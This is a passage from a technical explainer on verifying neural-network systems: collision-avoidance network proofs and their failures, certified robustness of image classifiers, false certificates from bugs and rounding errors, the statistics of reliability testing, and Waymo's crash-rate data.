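Teuber and colleagues applied the method to vertical collision-avoidance networks, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each previous advisory has its own network. They took the envelope from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues. The intruder flew level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the pilot's aircraft, and the two aircraft were between 6 and 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

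| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
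| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

A counterexample region is a set of inputs where the network acts as a single linear function and at least one input leads to a forbidden advisory. The regions differ in size, so counting them does not measure how likely a failure is.

One of the failures follows an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network switches to an advisory to descend at that rate, and six seconds later the aircraft are dangerously close, although a safe advisory had been available.

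Rough arithmetic shows why such a late reversal is dangerous. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, would gain 150 feet in six seconds. If it reverses at a third of the acceleration of gravity, the model's minimum for a strengthened descent, it needs almost five seconds to go from climbing to descending at the same rate. By then it is back at its starting altitude, and after six seconds it is only about 33 feet lower. If the intruder is flying level at that starting altitude, continuing the climb would provide the required 100 feet of vertical separation, but reversing would not.

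The two safe results also have limits. They exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, so they do not cover cases where a network fails to raise an alert. Each new advisory also selects the network for the next second, so the system can switch from one of the two safe networks to an unsafe one. When the team let the intruder climb or descend, even a partial search found collisions for both networks that had been safe in level flight.

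Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier proof that VerticalCAS is safe for all time against a level intruder seems to conflict with this table, but they used smaller networks and tighter limits on how pilots respond. They also started from the beginning of an encounter, whereas Teuber and colleagues considered every state from which a collision was still avoidable, including some that the system may never reach in normal flight.

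### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent closed-loop research has mostly turned to examples other than aircraft collision avoidance. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests its methods on a cart, a simplified car with four state variables, and an aircraft attitude controller with six. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine the networks and physics of all time steps into one graph and apply branch and bound to it. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but their guarantees cover a fixed number of steps, and they still describe scalability as the central obstacle.

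Christensen and colleagues instead guarantee that their corrected versions of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS match the original lookup table at every grid point. They compare the networks with the table at each point and store the correct advisory wherever the two disagree. For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone are right at 99.65% of the points, and the networks and stored corrections together take up less than five megabytes.

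This guarantee does not depend on how well the networks generalise, but matching the table does not prove that aircraft stay apart. It also requires more computation as the domain widens. Each part of HorizontalCAS has only 53,792 grid points, partly because both speeds are fixed. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of the ACAS Xu standard would need about 1.2 billion.

### Were the failures foreseeable?

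In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer had already failed to verify HorizontalCAS at equal speeds. They warned that an intruder with at least as much control over its motion as the other aircraft could chase that aircraft into a collision. Engineers therefore had reason to look for failures when a slow drone faced a fast intruder.

The particular failures would have been much harder to predict. Bak and Tran's intruder flies straight and does not pursue the drone, and nothing in the narrower results suggested that the system would steer a drone from safety into a collision. The collision with a 390-foot-per-second intruder probably happened because the direction "directly behind" can be written as either −180 or 180 degrees. Seconds before the collision, the input jumps from one value to the other, and the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. A proof for one pair of speeds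 does not reveal a fault like this elsewhere in the range.

In VerticalCAS, the guaranteed separation shrank before the proof failed, so it might be a better warning sign than a verdict of "safe". As Julian and Kochenderfer allowed more variation in the pilot's acceleration, in steps of one foot per second squared, the smallest vertical separation at the critical moment fell from 390 feet to 375, 215, 200, 113 and 101. The next step reduced it to 12 feet, below the required 100.

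HorizontalCAS could no longer be proven safe once the turn rates were slightly uncertain, even though its guaranteed separation without that uncertainty was 1,046 feet, more than twice the required 500. Turning errors add up in a closed loop, so an error of a tenth of a degree per second becomes eight degrees of heading over 80 seconds. The verification method's approximation errors accumulate in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the lost margin was a real loss of separation.

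## How does certified robustness change with more pixels and more classes?

The aircraft networks take five numbers as input and choose among five advisories. An image classifier may take 150,000 numbers and choose among 1,000 labels, and complete verifiers leave many image problems unsolved even for small networks. Two incomplete methods need less computation and use a formula to compute a certified radius for each input. They work on very large classifiers, so researchers can measure how certificates change as images gain pixels and tasks gain classes.

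Both methods usually measure Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness values. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps, or 36 values to change by 6 steps each.

### A radius from a limit on how fast scores change

A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance t never moves its list of class scores by more than Lt. Suppose "cat" has the highest score and "dog" the second highest. The quickest way to close the gap is to lower "cat" and raise "dog" equally. The two scores are separate coordinates, so by Pythagoras each can move by at most Lt/√2, and the gap shrinks by at most √2 × Lt. The label cannot change while that is smaller than the gap, which gives

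certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

With L = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the radius is 0.141, or about 36/255. Computing it takes one run of the network.

Finding a small L is hard. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix stretches distances by at most some factor, and a ReLU never stretches them, so the product of the layers' factors is a valid L for the whole network, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their factors is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is about a million. Designers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so every factor is 1.

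A wide gap between class scores is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. Brau and colleagues plot this gap around one CIFAR-10 photograph for two networks. In an ordinary network, the gap starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network, which has a bounded Lipschitz constant, certifies a radius of about 0.24.

### A radius from a noisy vote

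Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to the image many times, has the network classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the image can move before that answer can change. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every brightness value. If the winning class gets a share pA of the votes and the runner-up gets pB, then

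certified radius = (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(pA) − Ψ⁻¹(pB)).

Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A standard Gaussian variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9, so Ψ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Ψ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced these votes. With two classes, as the image moves in some direction, the winning class loses votes fastest if the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to that direction. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the winner's side, this boundary must be 1.28σ from the image. Moving the image that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. Any other network with a 90% vote keeps its answer for at least that distance, so the safe radius is 1.28σ, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the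 vote shares alone, because a network with a flat boundary would change its answer there.

Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. The noise limits the change in each vote share, after Ψ⁻¹ is applied, to at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the network's weights are. The difference between two transformed shares therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing that difference by 2/σ gives the same formula.

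The certificate covers the vote, not the network's answer to the original image. It is statistical because nobody can compute a large network's vote shares exactly, so they have to be estimated from samples. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reports that large radii typically require 100,000 runs or more. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, pA is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 3.81σ. Certifying 5σ at that confidence would take about 24 million unanimous runs.

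### More classes

The Lipschitz formula shows how a new class can reduce a radius. Suppose L = 1, "cat" scores 2.0 and its closest rival, "dog", scores 1.4, so the radius is 0.42. Adding "lynx" with a score of 1.8 cuts the radius to 0.14, while adding "teapot" with a score of 0.3 doesn't change it. In practice, adding classes means retraining the network, which changes all the scores, so only experiments can show how large the effect is.

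The best current data come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which presents a family of image classifiers designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their layers rotate vectors, shift parts of the image by one position and take absolute values, none of which can increase the distance between two inputs. They avoid attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. The table shows two designs, one with 256 million parameters and one with a billion. "Clean" accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

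| Dataset | Classes | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 256 million | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 0.77 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, random subset | 400 | 1 billion | 1 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 0.58 |
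| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% | 0.52 |

Certified accuracy falls whenever the number of classes rises, partly because ordinary accuracy also falls. The last column accounts for this by giving the share of correct answers that are also certified.

Certified accuracy drops by 29.1 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. If the ratio of certified to standard accuracy had stayed at 0.86, the drop would have been 23.8 points. About four fifths of the loss therefore comes from the network getting more images wrong, and the rest comes from smaller margins on the images it gets right. The ratio does not change from CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet, so lower standard accuracy explains the whole loss there.

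Besides the number of classes, these datasets differ in training images per class, similarity between classes, and image size. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. CIFAR-100 also has classes that look more alike, such as maple and oak trees, while CIFAR-10 has one class for cats and one for trucks. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class, like CIFAR-100, but its images have four times as many pixels.

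The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because both rows use the same design and collection of photographs. Certified accuracy falls by 8.9 points, and lower accuracy accounts for 6.7 of them. Similarity between classes still plays a part. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, and a random 400 classes will leave out most of them, so the remaining breeds have fewer similar classes to be confused with. It is hard to call this a confound, though, because adding classes to a real system usually means drawing finer distinctions.

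Two older experiments measured resistance to attacks rather than certified robustness. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained nine classifiers on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, varying the number of digit classes. Robustness fell as classes were added, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. Holding the total fixed leaves fewer images per class, so a shortage of data could still explain that decline. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found a similar but noisier decline on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs.

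Theory also suggests some loss even with unlimited data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function turns hidden Gaussian variables, such as pose and lighting, into images. If the classes are equally common, a typical image is closer to a boundary when there are more classes. Their formula limits how far the hidden variables can move before the label of a typical (median) image changes. The limit is 0.67 standard deviations with two classes, 0.36 with ten, 0.25 with a hundred and 0.20 with a thousand. It applies to every classifier but falls slowly, by only a fifth between a hundred classes and a thousand. Real images may not fit the assumptions, and LipNeXt's losses are mostly of accuracy, which this theory does not address.

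### More pixels

Neither formula contains the number of pixels. Whether more pixels weaken a certificate depends on the distance measure and on how much noise the images can tolerate.

Many safety questions concern small changes across the whole image, such as sensor noise, rather than large changes in a few places. If each of d brightness values changes by t, the Euclidean distance is t√d. A radius r therefore guarantees protection against changes of up to r/√d in every value at once. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values and a standard ImageNet input has 150,528.

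| | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Change allowed in every value by a radius of 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| Radius needed to allow 1/255 in every value | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Radius needed to allow 8/255 in every value | 1.74 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, a radius of 1 is too small to cover a change of one brightness step in every value, but it covers larger changes in fewer places. Cohen and colleagues note that it allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, or 25 steps in each of 100 pixels.

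LipNeXt's 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is for a radius of 36/255, which by the same conversion allows every value to change by only 0.65 of a step. Hu and colleagues also report 58.8% at a radius of 72/255, which is large enough to cover a full step in every value.

A different kind of noise might seem to offer a way around this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that it can help very little. They consider a family of distances indexed by a number p. Euclidean distance has p = 2, larger values of p give more weight to the largest change, and p = ∞ counts only the largest change in any single value. For p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify is

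O(1/d^(1/2 − 1/p)),

meaning at most some constant times 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), for a given noise level and given vote shares. For p = ∞ this is 1/√d. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so the limit on the change per value is seven times smaller. For p = 4 it is about 2.6 times smaller, and for Euclidean distance the exponent is zero, so the bound does not shrink at all.

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all d brightness values. Raising every value by t raises the sum by td. Independent noise with standard deviation σ partly cancels out, so it moves the sum by only about σ√d. The deliberate change therefore moves the sum as much as the noise does once t reaches about σ/√d. Changing the shape of the noise distribution makes little difference, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian.

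The theorem covers only noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every value, although Kumar and colleagues found even worse bounds for some other kinds of noise. It also applies only to guarantees based on the vote shares alone, which must hold for every network that could have produced those shares. A particular network may be much more robust, and a method that uses more information may be able to show it. Kumari and colleagues describe one that also samples from a second noise distribution and can certify Euclidean radii that grow with √d, but it requires more computation.

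Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) tested the law in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 48 and 64, which adds pixels without changing the scene or the ten classes. The certified change per value was proportional to σ/√d, as predicted. Doubling an image's side length quadruples the number of values, so the certified change per value halves at a fixed noise level.

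But the noise level can increase with image size. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. This is because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise. If an image is enlarged to twice its width and height and given noise with standard deviation 2σ, averaging each block of four pixels recovers the small image with noise σ. A network that does this averaging gets the same votes as before, but σ in the radius formula has doubled, so the Euclidean radius doubles. Since √d also doubles, the certified change per value, which is the radius divided by √d, stays the same.

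This case is favourable because the extra pixels repeat information already present. If the task relies on the extra pixels for fine detail, such as small print or the markings that separate two species of bird, averaging removes information the classifier needs and the noise cannot grow as much. Adding pixels then weakens the certificate per value.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, give an upper bound on the certified radius that multiplies 1/√d by the radius of a ball containing most of the noise. For Gaussian noise with fixed σ, the ball's radius grows in proportion to √d, so the two factors cancel. They state that the bound falls as 1/√d even for the Euclidean radius, which seems to contradict Cohen and colleagues. Their plot shows a decline because it sets σ to 1/√d, so larger images get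 less noise per value. Their method splits an image into two smaller ones and averages the votes on each, which improved both accuracy and certified radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### How much larger models and more data recover

Certified accuracy has risen on each of these datasets while their class and pixel counts have stayed the same. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters reached 35.0% certified accuracy, and LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, reaches 41.2%. At a radius of 1, the figures are 14.2% and 22.4%.

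Hu and colleagues also varied the size of LipNeXt on the 400-class subset. Widening the network from about 64 million parameters to a billion raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. This 7.1-point gain is smaller than the 8.9 points lost in going from 400 classes to 1,000. Making the network deeper stopped helping after 64 layers.

Enlarging a model can also lower its certified accuracy when training data are scarce. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the 256-million-parameter version of LipNeXt had higher clean accuracy than the 64-million version (85.0% against 81.5%) but lower certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 (43.3% against 45.9%). Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset and added images from a generative model to the training set.

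| LipNeXt at a radius of 36/255 | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: certified | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters, original data | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| 256 million, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 62.1% | 51.2% |
| 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 63.6% | 55.2% |

In the last row, the certified share of correct answers is 0.88 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100, so the gap between the two datasets has almost closed. This suggests that at small radii, a lack of data caused much of the robustness loss that had seemed to come from extra classes. But at a radius of 108/255, the shares are still 0.60 and 0.44, and the gap in clean accuracy also remains wide.

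Extra training data brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. They also cite a scaling law for networks that are tested with attacks rather than certified. The best of these networks reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Reaching the predicted plateau of around 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations.

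Training for a larger radius again lowered clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter network trained for a radius of 36/255 correctly classified 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 41.0% for the one trained for a radius of 1.

Requiring certainty rather than high probability also lowers the share of images that can be certified. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified about 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. Seven years later, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, but its certificate is deterministic and takes one run rather than tens of thousands, which matters for a system that has to respond quickly.

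### Certificates that were false

All these figures are reliable only if the program computing the radius is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make a published Lipschitz certifier issue false certificates (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*).

The first was a bug in the calculation of L. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier mishandled the small weights and computed a tiny L. As a result, it certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that radius that made the network misclassify 8,682 of the certified images.

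The second bug was that the certifier certified an answer as robust at any radius when all the class scores were equal, although the slightest change could break the tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such a tie. The third bug was a rounding error that made the certifier compute an L of 0 when the weights were extremely small.

Another problem was that the certifier estimated each layer's stretching factor with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with a method that approaches from above, wrote a new certifier that uses exact fractions, and proved the code correct with the program verifier Dafny.

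Making the program correct barely reduced certified accuracy. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, the new program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old one. The main drawback was computing time, which grew with the size of the input. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, whose images have about four times as many values.

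Even the verified program assumes that the classifier does exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this assumption affects the certificates. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search at the usual radii found none.

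An attacker who could choose the weights, however, could make the verified program issue false certificates. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes nearly cancel and L stays the same. But in the common 32-bit format, numbers near a million are spaced 1/16 apart, so the network loses much of the detail in its scores. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly. The verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For similarly altered networks, at least 2.5% of certificates were false on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 7.9% on CIFAR-10.

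Increasing L cannot fix this, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray computes a separate upper bound on the total rounding error and requires the gap between scores to exceed that bound too. Most of the networks tested lose few certificates as a result. More are lost on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network at higher precision recovers most of them.

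Smoothing has similar problems. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes how to build models that are certified at chosen points despite having adversarial examples nearby. It also presents a corrected procedure that adds almost no overhead in image classification. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited rounding errors to attack several kinds of certifier and proposed computing with intervals that contain the exact result. They knew of no certified classifier in actual use at the time.

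LipNeXt's figures need some caution for the same reason. Hu and colleagues train it in a 16-bit format and use an approximation that lets its matrices drift slightly from orthogonal. They correct this drift once per training pass. Brau and colleagues note that the Lipschitz constant is then only as reliable as the arithmetic of the whole process. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1% more than assumed, the true constant could be 3% higher and some radii too large. This would barely change the comparison between datasets, but a certificate is supposed to hold without allowing for such errors.

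### Changes outside the radius

Many harmless changes to a photograph are far larger than any certified radius. Brightening every value by 5% of the full range moves an ImageNet picture by 19.4, and most people would hardly notice. Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of images at a radius of 3. Shifting the camera slightly or photographing the same scene in fog also changes most of the pixels. Researchers can certify robustness to some of these changes by describing them with a few numbers, such as an angle or a brightness level, but each change needs its own specification.

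Certified labels can also be wrong. Of the images that Tobler and colleagues' program certified, the network had misclassified 0.4% for MNIST, 5% for Fashion MNIST and 22% for CIFAR-10. All three datasets have ten classes, so the difference comes from how hard the images are to classify. A system in use has no true labels to check against, so it cannot identify which certified answers are wrong. Rejecting images with a small radius removes only those near a decision boundary, and some misclassified images are far from one.

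The Lipschitz formula gives a radius for any array of pixels, including images unlike any in the training set. A CIFAR-10 classifier shown a bicycle must assign it one of ten labels, none of which is correct. If it scores "horse" well above the rest, that answer gets a valid certificate. The 73.2% is an average over test photographs from the same collection as the training set. On other kinds of photographs, the radii remain valid, but the share of correct answers could be anything.

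## What does testing prove, and what is left of it when conditions change?

For large systems, proofs cover only some of the properties that matter. Engineers use testing to estimate the rest, such as how often a classifier's label is right. Testing has an advantage over proof because the number of tests needed does not depend on the number of possible inputs or the size of the network. But the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

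### From a clean test run to a failure rate

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

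| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests (4.6/p instead of 3/p), whereas showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. One failure during the run raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 4.7/n. If the developer then repairs the fault, the repaired system is a new one, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

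Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft. In their example, the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, which is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Demonstrating the rate at 95% confidence through a test with no failures would take three times as long.

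Fixing bugs and extrapolating the trend may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but failures would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

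The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely. By the same calculation, if software receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the expected test time is only 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring very reliable software is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

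Simulation also makes tests faster, but the bound then applies only to the inputs the simulator generates. Random sampling can still miss rare failures. For example, Bak and Tran's backward search found a fast-drone collision that did not appear in their simulated encounters.

### When part of the use is new

Suppose a share q of later use falls in conditions that the tests never included, while the rest looks just like the tests. The tests give no information about the new share. In the worst case the system always fails there, so the bound on the overall failure rate becomes

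(1 − q) × p + q.

If p is one in a million and q is 1%, the bound is 0.010001, or about 1%, so a small change in conditions has made it ten thousand times weaker.

The worst case can happen, as it did when the toy network from the first section met negative numbers.

The bound rises linearly with q, but when p is small, even a tiny q can raise it by a large factor. If p is one in a million, a q of one in a million roughly doubles the bound. More testing in the old conditions barely helps. If 1% of use is new and the old conditions have a bound of one in a thousand, the overall bound is 1.10%. A thousand times as many tests would lower it only to 1.00%.

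Tests in the new conditions help much more. If 30,000 tests there produce no failures, they give a bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate in those conditions. Because these conditions make up only 1% of use, they add one in a million to the bound on the overall failure rate. Confidence in the combined bound is slightly lower, because either of the two bounds could be wrong. This approach works only if someone notices that the conditions are new and finds a way to reproduce them.

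Some systems need a separate bound for each kind of condition, because the developer may not know how common each kind will be, or because an average may hide a danger to one group, such as children getting off a bus. Bounding K kinds separately takes K times as many tests. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of road, three times of day and ten cities make 600 combinations. Bounding the failure rate in each at one in a million takes 1.8 billion tests without a failure, instead of the 3 million needed for a single overall bound. For 95% confidence that all 600 bounds hold, the total is about 5.6 billion.

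Sampling from real use does not avoid this problem. If a condition makes up a thousandth of the sample, 3 million tests without a failure include only about 3,000 under that condition, which is enough to bound the failure rate there at one in a thousand.

### Assumptions that make the loss gradual

The bound weakens much more slowly if use differs from the tests only in how common each situation is. Suppose no input is more than B times as likely in use as it was in the tests (a bounded density ratio). Each failing input then adds at most B times as much to the failure rate, so a bound of p becomes B × p. If rain made up 5% of the tests and makes up 20% of use, and nothing else has changed, B is 4 and a bound of one in a million becomes four in a million.

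This assumption fails when use includes anything that could not have appeared in the tests, because the ratio is then infinite. It is also hard to check for camera images, because an engineer can count rainy days but cannot calculate how likely a particular picture was. Statistical certificates for language models have the same problem with text.

Engineers can instead assume a limit on how much worse the system gets. If its failure rate in the new conditions is at most c times p, the overall bound is (1 − q)p + qcp. With c = 100 and q = 1%, the bound only roughly doubles, from one in a million to about two in a million. But the old test results do not support any particular value of c, so engineers have to justify it from knowledge of how the system works or from experience with similar systems.

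### The domain of a driverless car

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, provides the largest body of evidence on how well these assumptions hold in practice. It classes its system as Level 4 on SAE's automation scale. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, says a Level 4 vehicle drives without human intervention, but only within specific restricted areas.

Waymo's operational design domain is partly a map and partly a set of rules about conditions such as weather, and the company can change both quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.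 This interim remedy changed where and when the cars drove, but not how they handled water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo reduced q in the formula instead of trying to measure the failure rate in floods. This works for hazards that a forecast or a map can identify in advance, but a police officer who steps into the road to direct traffic is harder to exclude.

### How many miles are enough?

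*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

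Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could drive far enough to demonstrate safety before releasing the cars. Waymo has since covered nearly the first of these distances by running a ride-hailing service, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the 2013 death rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not give a separate result for deaths.

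The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Three crashes over that distance put the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate at 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

### Crash rates as the service grew

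Waymo published the same comparison for its first 170.7 million miles, up to December 2025, so the two sets of figures show what happened as the service grew. The table gives crashes that injured anyone, per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Area | Million miles by June 2026 | Waymo, to December 2025 | Waymo, to June 2026 | Human drivers | Difference from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
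| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | – | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's injury-crash rate fell in every city with both an earlier and a later figure. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for the added distance. The airbag-crash rate did not show the same improvement. In Los Angeles it rose from 0.21 to 0.28 per million miles, but the count rose only from about 8 crashes to 19 as mileage increased by 77%, so chance could explain the higher rate.

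Human drivers in San Francisco have 2.7 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Los Angeles, yet Waymo has fewer per mile in San Francisco than in Los Angeles. A developer therefore could not have predicted Waymo's rate in one city by applying a fixed percentage reduction to the human rate there. Atlanta's figure of 0.81 comes from about seven crashes, and the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, so it is too early to tell whether Atlanta is more like Austin or Los Angeles.

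Waymo's reduction in crashes relative to human drivers varies more by crash type than by city. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The pedestrian figure has stayed close to the 92% reduction Waymo reported after 56.7 million miles.

These figures provide little evidence about several of the conditions into which Waymo has expanded. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 cities by November 2026, but the comparison covers only five, none of which gets much snow. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it was preparing to drive without a human specialist in Denver, a snowier city. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo's charts do not break crashes down by road type, weather or time of day. Engineers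 therefore have no public series of crash rates to extend from tested conditions to new ones.

### Freeways

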